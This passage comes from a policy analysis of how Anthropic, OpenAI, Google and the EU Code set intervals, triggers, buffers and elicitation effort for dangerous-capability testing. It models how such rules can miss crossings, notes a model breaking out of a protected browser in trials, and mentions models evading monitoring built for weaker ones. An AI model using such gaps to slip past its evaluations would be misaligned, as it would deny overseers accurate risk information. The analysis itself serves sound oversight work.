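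A member of Anthropic's staff who had worked on the update replied that the policy already contained that commitment, and that Stein-Perlman seemed to be asking for what he had just described. Another reader then pointed out that the old interval appeared to run from the end of one assessment to the end of the next, while the new rule set when an assessment should start. The old method was awkward when nobody knew how long the tests would take, and had presumably caused the three-day overrun. This reader thought the change sensible but noted that it no longer guaranteed a finished assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended six months as the maximum, but it bothered him that an outsider could no longer state exactly what the company had committed to.

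The time between verdicts depends on whether a rule sets when an assessment starts or when it finishes. Under Anthropic's May 2025 text, which kept the six-month rule, testing and the decision should ideally finish within about a month of when the rule called for them. Two verdicts could therefore be seven months apart, whereas the original rule aimed for three. At the ninefold annual rate, effective compute grows 1.7× in three months and 3.6× in seven.

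Stein-Perlman thought a six-month interval was fine for the time being, but he expected to become uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He would then want a company to test the final version of each model before release, instead of relying on a result from several months earlier. He also recognized that testing just before release delays the product and gives the company a reason to rush.

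The staff member made a similar argument when answering a different criticism, that Anthropic had elicited too little capability from its models. He agreed that this was true to a significant degree, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have changed the verdict. So both men were accepting weaker testing because the danger seemed distant. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is a poor defence of a six-month interval now that Anthropic has told investors it may be about to meet its AI research threshold and METR estimates that its progress is about twice as fast as before.

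Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no compute interval. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis. These extra analyses could make the calendar interval matter much less, but they start only after somebody has noticed the increase in capability or risk.

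Version 3.4 also allows a risk report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted more time to make each report thorough, without having to add last-minute developments. The change may make little difference to detection inside the company, since staff can know that a model has crossed a threshold long before they publish anything, but it can delay what outside readers learn by up to a month. If a model comes into internal use the day after one report's cut-off and nobody decides it needs a separate analysis, the public might first read about its risks seven months later. At the doubled pace, effective compute grows about 13× in that time.

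### Whether deeper testing makes up for rarer testing

Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is a claim about a trade: fewer rounds, but better ones. A simple model shows how much better they have to be. Suppose a company runs an assessment every τ months, and each one detects a crossing with probability *s*, independently of the others. A crossing is equally likely to happen at any point in an interval, so the average wait until the next assessment is τ/2. On average it takes 1/*s* assessments to get a detection, and each one after the first adds another τ months. The mean delay between crossing and detection is therefore

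τ/2 + τ(1/*s* − 1) = τ(1/*s* − 1/2).

With assessments every three months and a sensitivity of 0.6, the mean delay before detection is 3.5 months. If the company moves to six-month intervals and keeps the same tests, the delay doubles to seven months. The company would have to raise the sensitivity to about 0.92 to bring the delay back to 3.5 months.

| Sensitivity at three months | Mean delay | Sensitivity needed at six months for the same delay |
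|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 months | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 months | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 months | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 months | Not possible |
| 0.8 | 2.3 months | Not possible |

Even perfect tests every six months leave a mean detection delay of three months, the average wait for the next round. Testing every three months gives a shorter mean delay if sensitivity is above two thirds, so above that level no improvement in the tests can make up for moving to six-month intervals.

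So trading frequency for thoroughness makes most sense for a company whose tests are poor. This is awkward for the developer, because its best argument for testing less often is that its existing tests miss a lot. Anthropic had admitted as much in 2024, so its reasoning may well have been right. To confirm it, a screener would need estimates of the tests' sensitivity before and after the change. In its change log, Anthropic reports only that, in its experience, frequent rounds of testing got in the way of thorough ones.

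Mean delay is also only a proxy for the chance of a miss, which depends on when exposure begins. If exposure begins three months after the crossing, a three-month schedule always includes one assessment before then and detects 60% of crossings. A six-month schedule includes one only half the time, so it can't detect more than 50%, however good the tests are. If exposure begins six months after the crossing, the three-month schedule includes two assessments, which together detect 84%. A single deep assessment can match that with a sensitivity of 0.84, less than the 0.92 it needs to match the mean delay. Doing deeper but less frequent assessments is therefore a better choice for capabilities that take a long time to cause harm, and a bad one for those that are dangerous as soon as staff start using the model.

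A developer may be able to combine deep assessments with quick ones. Suppose it runs a deep assessment with a sensitivity of 0.8 every six months. With no other assessments, the mean delay is 4.5 months, which is worse than the original 3.5. Keeping a quick round with a sensitivity of 0.6 halfway between the deep ones reduces the mean delay to about 2.7 months. Anthropic's "routine" preliminary assessments could have served as the quick rounds, but their stated purpose was to check whether a model had improved enough to need full testing. A check on general improvement could miss a jump in one dangerous skill.

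### When every round has the same blind spot

The calculations so far assume that each round is an independent chance to find the crossing. But two rounds can miss the same capability, just as two tests can. If a team repeats the same tests, a capability those tests can't detect in March will go undetected again in June, which strengthens the case for depth.

Suppose the quick tests can never detect 20% of crossings and detect each of the others 75% of the time. Their sensitivity in a single round is still 0.6. The deeper tests can never detect 5% of crossings and detect each of the others 85% of the time, for a sensitivity of 0.81. The table shows the share of crossings that each schedule detects before exposure.

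| Exposure begins | Quick tests every three months, independent rounds | Quick tests every three months, shared blind spot | Deeper tests every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months after crossing | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 months after crossing | 84% | 75% | 81% |
| 12 months after crossing | 97% | 80% | 93% |

If the rounds are independent, frequent testing does better in every row. If they share a blind spot, deeper testing does better from six months on, and adding more quick rounds would never raise their total above 80%. Even then, frequent testing does much better when exposure comes after three months, because half the time the deeper assessment hasn't happened yet.

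These figures are invented, and they leave out the model's continued growth. A capability that barely exceeds the threshold in March may be obvious by June, so a real second round is probably more likely to detect it than the first, even with unchanged tests. Growth also makes each month of delay more serious, because the model is further past the threshold when somebody notices. A mean delay of 3.5 months allows 1.9× growth beyond the threshold at the ninefold rate and 3.6× at the doubled rate.

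A developer that wants credit for deeper testing should be able to name capabilities that the new tests can detect and the old ones could not. If it used the extra time only to repeat the old tests on more examples, its scores would be more precise, but it would still miss those capabilities.

### How the interval uses up the buffer

Whether an interval between assessments is safe depends on the size of the buffer, because the buffer has to cover any growth in effective compute before the next assessment. Under Anthropic's original numbers, a model just below the alert could grow by 4× before its next assessment. The buffer was 6×, which left a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for error. A 6× interval would have left no margin, so any mistake in the tests or in the estimate of effective compute could have let a model cross the dangerous capability threshold unnoticed.

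A factor of 1.5 amounts to only about 2.2 months of progress at the ninefold rate and 1.1 months at the doubled rate. Testing uses up part of that time, since the company may go on improving the model while the evaluators work. A month of testing corresponds to a factor of 1.2 at the ninefold rate and 1.44 at the doubled rate, and the latter is nearly the whole 1.5.

The progress made between scheduled assessments also has to fit inside the buffer. On Anthropic's 2024 estimate of 35-fold growth a year, progress comes to 2.4× in three months and 5.9× in six. The old three-month interval would therefore have left a comfortable margin within a 6× buffer, but the new six-month interval would have used up nearly all of it. At the ninefold rate, six months of progress comes to 3×, which leaves a factor of two. At the doubled rate, six months would take a model that started just below the alert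 1.5× past the threshold.

Anthropic removed the 6× buffer in the same revision that lengthened the interval to six months. It explained in its change log that the science was immature and that new research can make specific methods outdated. The buffer had also meant little in practice, since the tests in one area could never establish it. But anyone can check a new interval against a fixed buffer, and without one, a screener had no number to compare six months with.

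In place of the buffer, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve test results before the next full round. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4×. Both measures are sensible, and a good forecast would be better than a fixed number because it can follow the pace of progress. However, Anthropic called the forecasts an open research question and hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgements about risk. Forecasters have also done badly on this question, as the surprise over the 2026 acceleration showed. A screener should ask to compare past forecasts with the actual results, and treat the buffer as weaker if the company can't provide them.

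### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets its alert thresholds to cover the gap between full assessments. It can base an alert on expert judgement as well as test results. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the capability threshold and prepares a response.

The principle is sound, but the framework doesn't specify how large the buffer is beyond placing alerts "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds. It also sets no fixed interval between assessments. Google ties full assessments to new frontier models and substantially changed versions, so the gap an alert has to cover depends on Google's release schedule. An outsider can't tell from the text whether the buffer is large enough.

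Someone with access to the test results could check whether the alert leaves enough room for a longer interval. In the earlier example of a virology test, the alert was at 60% and models that scored 80% could give a novice real help. If scores rise by two points a month, the 20-point buffer lasts ten months, which is enough to cover a six-month gap. If they rise by four points a month, it lasts five months, and a model just below the alert could reach 80% before the next assessment. Google would then have to lower the alert to about 56% to cover the six months, and further to leave any room for error.

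Under Google's framework, the company "may" test more often or adjust its alerts if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, but it doesn't have to do either. Google may also adjust an alert after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable. This is sometimes right, because an easy test can set off an alert long before a model is dangerous. But raising an alert without changing the capability threshold shrinks the buffer, and Google can do this without publishing a new version of the framework. A screener should therefore ask for the history of each alert, including when Google last moved it, in which direction, and what rate of progress the company assumed.

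## Rules on which models and versions are assessed

A developer can keep all its tests and still find fewer dangerous capabilities if it runs them on fewer models or versions. Suppose a company has an excellent biology test but revises its framework to require the test only for newly trained models. If an update to an older model then pushes it past the biology threshold, the test won't detect this unless staff choose to run it. Such a revision affects step (a) and is easy to overlook because the pages on testing methods may not change.

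Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replaced triggers based on numbers with triggers based largely on judgement.

### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change," before, during and after training. This included running them whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The compute threshold gave staff a number to check, and it applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

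Version 2, from April 2025, has no such number. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. The company gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally;
- any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it;
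- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, that makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability." A distilled model is one trained to imitate another, usually larger, model.

The biggest loss is in testing during training. The 2023 text required testing a half-trained model if it had three times its predecessor's effective compute. The introduction to version 2, from 2025, still mentions measuring capabilities during development, but the clause on scope commits OpenAI to assessing a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training) only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

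Under a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from a model it has found to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" might mean only safeguards, but the footnote is attached to the list of what OpenAI must test, so staff could easily take the phrase to include tests.

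The footnote treats quantization, distillation and fine-tuning alike, though they are very different. Quantizing a model rarely makes it more capable, and a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it imitates. But fine-tuning can include months of reinforcement learning, which seems to have produced much of the industry's recent progress. If OpenAI exempted only quantized models and weaker distilled ones, a screener would have little reason to object.

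The footnote now matters less for cybersecurity, because OpenAI has been releasing models it treats as High in that area since February 2026, and the exemption doesn't cover their descendants. But OpenAI already has safeguards for High, so a descendant would normally need a new cyber assessment only if it could plausibly reach Critical.

Version 2 also closes a gap by explicitly covering cases where a company gives an existing model new features or lets customers fine-tune it. These changes don't affect effective compute, so the 2× rule would not have applied, though the 2023 promise to catch any non-trivial change might have. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and that it wanted automated tests it could run more frequently. That is a good reason not to rely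 on a compute trigger alone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the trigger instead of adding to it.

### Google's change came in stages

In May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models at every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It meant its tests to match these intervals by triggering an alert before a model came within a 6× increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a capability threshold.

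Version 2, released in February 2025, dropped both numbers. Google intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly," along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It would also assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training, "where appropriate."

Version 3, in September 2025, introduced the release trigger. Google would assess a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and a later version if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." A screener who compared version 3 only with version 2 would see a vague rule become more definite. Version 2 had dropped version 1's numerical rule more than seven months earlier, so the screener also has to compare version 3 with version 1.

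The April 2026 update, version 3.1, made a smaller change. In version 3, Google said it would reassess a model version that had materially improved because the improvement might have undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, Google made that explanation a second condition for reassessment. Staff can therefore skip the assessment for a model version that performs much better if they think the old reasoning still holds.

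*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post written for the AI governance research group GovAI, says the update makes it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions. The post also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Both points are fair, because the added condition makes the procedure more explicit but also gives the company's own judgement more weight.

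Google's definition of a model widens the effect, because it counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A model that has gone through a year of reinforcement learning can therefore still be a "subsequent version," which gets a full assessment only if it meets both conditions. Tying assessment to release widens the effect further. Since version 3 of the framework, the only assessment Google firmly requires of a new model is the one before external release, whereas the testing clauses in versions 1 and 2 did not depend on release.

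Staff could use a new model for months before then. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant threshold, but it sets no deadline for assessing a model that only staff use. It runs its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, and it can also judge a model's research ability from Google's own pace of progress. These provisions may work well, but a screener can't rely on them as they could on a fixed deadline.

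Google's staff compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version before it, and this part of Google's rule deserves copying. Suppose they treat a gain of five points on a general benchmark as material, and each update adds three. If they compared each update only with the previous one, none would ever qualify, although the model would have gained 12 points after four updates. Under Google's method, the second update would qualify because the model would have gained six points since its last full assessment.

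### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic made the most thorough change. In February 2026, it replaced its trigger for assessing models with a requirement to publish risk reports every three to six months and extra analyses for models it judges significantly more capable or dangerous.

In each report, Anthropic covers every model it has publicly deployed. It also covers any internal model that it determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. That always includes models it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This last condition is unusually easy to apply because it depends on how staff use the model rather than on an estimate of its capabilities.

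The coverage is broad and includes even old and minor public models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund welcome the inclusion of internal models because a model can be dangerous before release. They also point out that the reports rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

But covering a model in a report is different from testing it at a given point. Anthropic no longer sets an amount of growth at which it must test, and it says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its duty to test is now indirect and comes from the reports. Like the system cards that companies publish with new models, the reports include evaluation results, so Anthropic needs tests to support what it writes about each model.

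This leaves a gap for small releases. Suppose Anthropic releases a fine-tuned version the day after a risk report and doesn't consider it significantly more capable than earlier models. The version may not need its own analysis, and the next regular report could be six months away. If a crossing were found then, it would still be a miss, because the public would have had the model until that point. Anthropic may well test such a version before release anyway, and its standing protections against weapons misuse would reduce the harm. A screener should ask which tests the company runs on every release, even those it considers minor.

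### Capabilities taken off the list

A model can also be assessed under a framework that no longer covers the capability in question. OpenAI measures its Tracked Categories in each deployment the framework covers. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, to a list of areas for further research. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's version 3 removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations without explanation, though cyber operations had never been a formal category there.

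For a capability that nobody measures any more, *a* is effectively zero. A company may have good reasons to stop measuring a capability. OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material, which a model can't supply, and that the company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Companies also add capabilities, as Google did with harmful manipulation in version 3 of its framework. A screener should estimate the detection probability separately for each capability, because an average could hide the loss of one.

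### The same versions under old and new rules

The table applies the OpenAI and Google texts to four invented cases and shows when each calls for an assessment.

| Model or version | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model about to go on general release | Yes | Yes | If it has reached the next interval | Yes |
| Model in training, at 3× its predecessor's effective compute | Yes | If forecasts justify it | Not yet | If Google finds it appropriate |
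| Model for staff only, at 7× its predecessor's effective compute | Yes | If it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Yes | If Google finds it appropriate |
| Released model after four more months of fine-tuning | If the change is non-trivial | If the gain is unexpectedly significant | Yes | If it meets both conditions |

Google's 2024 entries state aims, which are weaker than commitments. Its newer rule is also stricter in one respect, because a new frontier model released a month after the last round of tests now needs another round, which the 2024 text might not have required. For both companies, the firm testing rule has shifted towards release, and coverage of models in training or internal use has weakened. This matters most for capabilities that can do harm inside the company, such as hacking or automated AI research, and less for a biological threshold if the main danger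 comes from novices among the public.

### The cost of checking first

Google's rule for updated versions has two stages. A cheap check looks for a material change, and the company runs a full assessment only if the check finds one. Suppose the check flags 80% of the versions that have crossed a threshold, and the full assessment recognises 90% of those it receives. The company then catches

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

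of crossings. If it fully assessed every version, it would catch 90%. The share it misses has risen from 10% to 28%, although both stages look good on their own.

The 72% figure assumes that the two stages fail independently, but it doesn't depend much on that assumption. If the check also misses every crossing that the full assessment would miss, the company catches 80% of crossings. If the two never miss the same crossing, it catches 70%.

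The share of crossings the company catches depends far more on how often the check runs. If the company checks two checkpoints of a version before release, and the checks are independent, at least one will flag the crossing 96% of the time. The company then catches 86% of crossings. With three checks it catches 89%, almost as many as if it had assessed everything. Google checks various checkpoints after post-training, so it may check a version several times.

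But repeated checks, like repeated tests, can all miss the same crossings. Suppose the check can never detect 15% of crossings, because in those cases the dangerous skill improves without affecting general scores, and detects the others often enough to flag 80% overall. However often the company repeats it, the check can't flag more than 85%, and the company can't catch more than 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%. Adding a short test of the dangerous skill itself would help more than checking more often. Under its current rule, Google "may" run lighter versions of its danger tests at this stage, including automated benchmarks. Changing "may" to "will" would make the rule considerably stronger with little extra effort.

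The developer can also make the check easier to set off. Imagine 100 updated versions a year, of which five have crossed a threshold. The company might choose between three rules:

| Rule | Full assessments a year | Crossings found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every version | 100 | 4.5 |
| Check flags 80% of crossings and 20% of other versions | 23 | 3.6 |
| Check flags 95% of crossings and 40% of other versions | 43 | 4.3 |

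The more cautious check requires 20 more assessments a year than the other and catches most of the crossings the other misses. Both involve far less work than assessing everything, so a two-stage rule can be reasonable. The screener needs to know where the company set the threshold for assessment and what evidence it had for that choice, and the words "material" and "plausible" convey neither.

### Judging a result before the test

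These rules are somewhat circular, because somebody has to judge whether a model might be dangerous in order to decide whether to test it. The problem is clearest in Google's glossary, where one example of a material capability increase is a version that reaches a capability threshold the previous version had not reached. If staff took this literally, they would have to know that the model had crossed the threshold before they could decide to test for that. OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant increases" has a similar problem, since a company can hardly know that an increase is larger than expected without measuring it. The wording also seems to leave out a large increase that everyone expected, though the "plausible chance" rule should cover that.

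The circularity does no harm if the first judgement uses different evidence from the full assessment. Google looks at a version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and OpenAI can use forecasts. This works when dangerous skills improve along with general ones, but fails when a narrow skill improves by itself. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on laboratory procedures for a pharmaceutical customer. The model's coding and mathematics scores would barely change, while its ability to guide someone through work on a pathogen might rise a lot.

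Vague words also hide how many small risks a company is accepting. Suppose staff regard anything below a 5% chance of crossing a threshold as implausible, and in one year they exempt 100 versions that each have a 2% chance. Each exemption looks sensible on its own, but on average two of those versions will have crossed the threshold. A screener inside the company can ask for the estimated chance behind each exemption and add up the estimates. If nobody recorded any, "plausible" has no fixed meaning in practice.

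OpenAI applies a more cautious standard when it interprets results. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It could use the same standard to decide which versions to assess, so that anyone who wanted to skip an assessment would have to show that existing evidence rules out a crossing.

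Some exemptions don't require anyone to guess the result of the assessment being skipped. Google can skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, but only if the responsible body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's exemption for risks that its safeguards already address works in a similar way, provided those safeguards still hold against the new model. They may not, since a more capable model may be better at getting around monitoring designed for an older one. A screener should still be much less concerned about these exemptions than about one that rests on a guess that the model isn't dangerous.

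At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether a model must be assessed, and its members know that requiring an assessment may delay a product. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave a related reason for rewriting its own policy: crossing a threshold could force costly protections or even a pause, so the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that one had been crossed. The same incentive applies earlier, when a company decides whether to test a model, and it is harder to spot there. If the company skips the test, there is no result for someone else to examine, as there would be if it had tested the model and played down the result.

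### What event triggers do better

Despite these problems, a trigger based on events can be better than a calendar. Suppose a company releases major updates in months 1, 2, 5 and 11, and runs full assessments only in months 6 and 12. If the updates in months 1 and 2 crossed a threshold, users would have them for five and four months before the company tested them. With a release trigger, the company would run four full assessments instead of two, but it would test every update before release.

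Even the two-stage rule that misses some crossings can catch more than the calendar rule. If exposure begins three months after a crossing, a six-monthly assessment will come in time for half of all crossings. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the calendar rule therefore catches 45% of them. A two-stage rule that runs before exposure catches 72%. The calendar rule catches even fewer crossings when updates go straight to the public, because almost no assessment comes between the crossing and the release.

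Event triggers also make assessments more frequent when progress accelerates. If a company starts releasing new models twice as often, it has to assess twice as often under the same framework.

Event-based triggers are weak because they depend on the company doing something that counts as an event. A model can become more dangerous without any change by its developer, because outsiders find better ways to prompt it or build better software around it. OpenAI monitors such developments and reassesses its evaluations "as needed," but it has no fixed date for doing so. Staff may also never regard a slow improvement in a model that only they use as an event. A calendar limit covers both cases. A revision that adds a release trigger and keeps the calendar limit is therefore a clear improvement. If a revision replaces the calendar limit with a release trigger, it gains one protection and loses another,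 and the screener has to work out which matters more.

### Astra and testing during development

OpenAI warned on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. The warning is the best public example of what testing before the release stage can achieve, because Astra was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and added isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the weights.

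The company then spent more than three weeks confirming the result. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

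The release came 27 days after the first warning. A rule tied only to release would have let the company wait until the final week to start testing. If it had, staff would have spent most of August developing and using a model with Critical cyber capability under the older, weaker controls. The breach at Hugging Face that summer, which did not involve Astra, had already shown that this kind of exposure can do real damage.

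It is less clear that OpenAI's written trigger was responsible. The company planned to release Astra, so version 2 required an assessment before release. It required one during development only if forecasts justified it, and OpenAI has not said whether it tested early because of that clause or by choice. The 2023 rule would have required tests during training regardless. A single success also doesn't show how often the current rule works, because there would be no announcement if a model went untested.

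So the case supports testing during development, but it provides little evidence on whether "plausible chance" is a good enough trigger. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is meant to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, so OpenAI seems to have concluded that the framework needs to cover more of the process. Once the new text appears, a screener can check whether it again requires tests during training and what triggers them.

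### The European Union's rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must define and justify trigger points in its own framework. It can base them on time, training compute, development stage, wider user access or the amount of computation a model uses to answer. At each point it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, which need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluation. Depending on the results, it then does a deeper or full assessment.

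The Code requires a developer to do a full assessment before putting a model on the European market. The developer must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because of further training or new tools. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code also applies the lighter tests to models still in development.

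Each developer chooses its own trigger points for the lighter tests, so one could test at every doubling of training compute and another only at the end of training. The screener has to look at the points themselves and the reasons given for them. The same goes for the conditions that would reopen an assessment. In the framework it wrote partly to meet the Code, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. If staff write down specific conditions before release, these work as event triggers that nobody can reinterpret later. "Users can fine-tune the model" would be specific enough, unlike "a large increase in capability".

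The Code also lets a developer skip independent external evaluation and the six-monthly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. METR (2025) gives such models their own section in its sample framework for companies that follow the Code, so the exemption is likely to become routine in company policies.

To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would raise the risk. This is a better standard than "material change" because it specifies a model to compare with and a result to look for, and a screener can check both.

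The benchmarks are the weak point in this exemption. Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so no successor can score higher, even if it is much better at hacking. If a developer used that benchmark for the comparison, every later model would pass that part of the test, and only the developer's own knowledge of the differences could rule out the exemption for a more dangerous model. Before accepting a claim that a new model is similarly safe, a screener should check that a better model could still score higher on the benchmarks.

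## Cuts in elicitation effort

Once a developer decides to assess a model, the result depends on how hard its evaluators work to bring out what the model can do. This effort largely determines step (c). A developer can easily cut this effort without anyone noticing, because the list of tests can stay the same. Two teams can give the same model the same hacking test and get very different scores if one team allows a single attempt without tools and the other spends a month building software to help the model.

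### What elicitation effort consists of

Evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because developers train models to turn down dangerous requests and tests usually count a refusal as a failure. If a model refuses 60% of the questions on a virology test and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 32%, though a user who got around the refusals might see something closer to 80%. In its first policy, Anthropic pointed out that someone could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Refusals during a test are therefore weak evidence of safety if a thief might get the weights.

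Evaluators can also train the model on the kind of work a test involves. For its first tests of autonomy, Anthropic planned to train the model in general computer use and on tasks similar but not identical to the test tasks. A model may fail a test despite having most of the knowledge it needs, because it has had too little practice with a command line. A little training can fix that, and an attacker with the weights could do the same training.

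Tools such as web search let a model do things it can't do by writing text alone. *Scaffolding* is software that runs the model in a loop, so it can plan, act, look at the result and try again. Without scaffolding, the model has to get a long task right in one pass.

The number of attempts matters most when success is easy to recognise. Anthropic's 2023 rule counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably improve a 10% success rate a good deal. A model set off the alarm if it passed half the tasks, which meant three of the five that Anthropic listed as placeholders. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it sets off the alarm 77% of the time with ten tries per task, 13% with three, and under 1% with one. Repeated attempts help an attacker much less with laboratory work, where a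 failure can waste weeks and the user may not know what went wrong.

The computing budget limits how long a model can reason and how many steps it can take. Anthropic set a maximum of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of a human expert's time, and planned to raise that maximum to account for known improvements it had not yet implemented. A fixed dollar limit buys more computation as prices fall, unlike a fixed limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

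Somebody also has to work out why a model failed. The same protocol required a person to read the records of the attempts and summarise why they failed. A model that keeps giving up or getting stuck in a loop may need only a change in scaffolding. A software fault and a missing capability can produce the same score, so evaluators may mistake one for the other if nobody reads the records.

All of this takes calendar time, and some of it has to happen in sequence. Evaluators must see a failure before they can fix it, and they must finish a round of fine-tuning before they can test the result. Doubling the staff therefore doesn't necessarily halve the time.

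### How much the effort adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts these gains on a common scale, the extra training compute that would improve a model by the same amount. If a model with a web browser does as well as one trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5×. Most of the techniques surveyed gained more than 5×, and some more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

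Readers can use this scale to compare an elicitation gap with an interval or a buffer, since developers have expressed those in effective compute too. But the figures are rough, because they come from published results rather than new experiments and each applies to particular benchmarks. Two techniques worth 5× each may not be worth 25× together, because they may fix the same failures. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train many models to reason step by step, so prompting for it probably adds less than it did then.

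The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of token budgets in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It ran seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance rose in line with the logarithm of the token budget and had not levelled off at the largest budget tested. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Testing only up to 10 million tokens would have seriously underestimated some of these models.

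When a threshold compares models with people, a larger budget for both can make a model look less dangerous. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the problem remains for thresholds such as Google's, which compares a model with a team of researchers. A screener therefore has to ask what budget each side had.

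OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on training a model for misuse. Before the company released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas.

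That result helped OpenAI decide to release the weights. The comparison is only as reliable as o3's rating, but the experiment makes it hard for a large developer to argue that worst-case training is impractical.

### How a gap hides a model

Suppose a model has three times the effective compute that should trigger an alert. If the elicitation gap is 2×, the model performs in tests like one with half its effective compute. It appears to be at 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times the alert level, so the evaluators catch it. If the gap is 5×, it appears to be at 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 times the alert level, and the evaluators see no reason to look more closely.

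The table extends the example to a company that runs an assessment after every 4× of growth and has a 6× buffer, as in Anthropic's first policy. A model that passes the alert level will be at 1× to 4× that level when it is next assessed. The third column assumes that every point in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

| Elicitation gap | Apparent position of the model (alert level = 1) | Share of models missed at the first assessment past the alert | Furthest past the capability threshold before the alert goes off |
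|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | None | Still below it |
| 2× | 1.5 | 50% | 1.3× |
| 3× | 1.0 | 79% | 2.0× |
| 5× | 0.6 | All | 3.3× |

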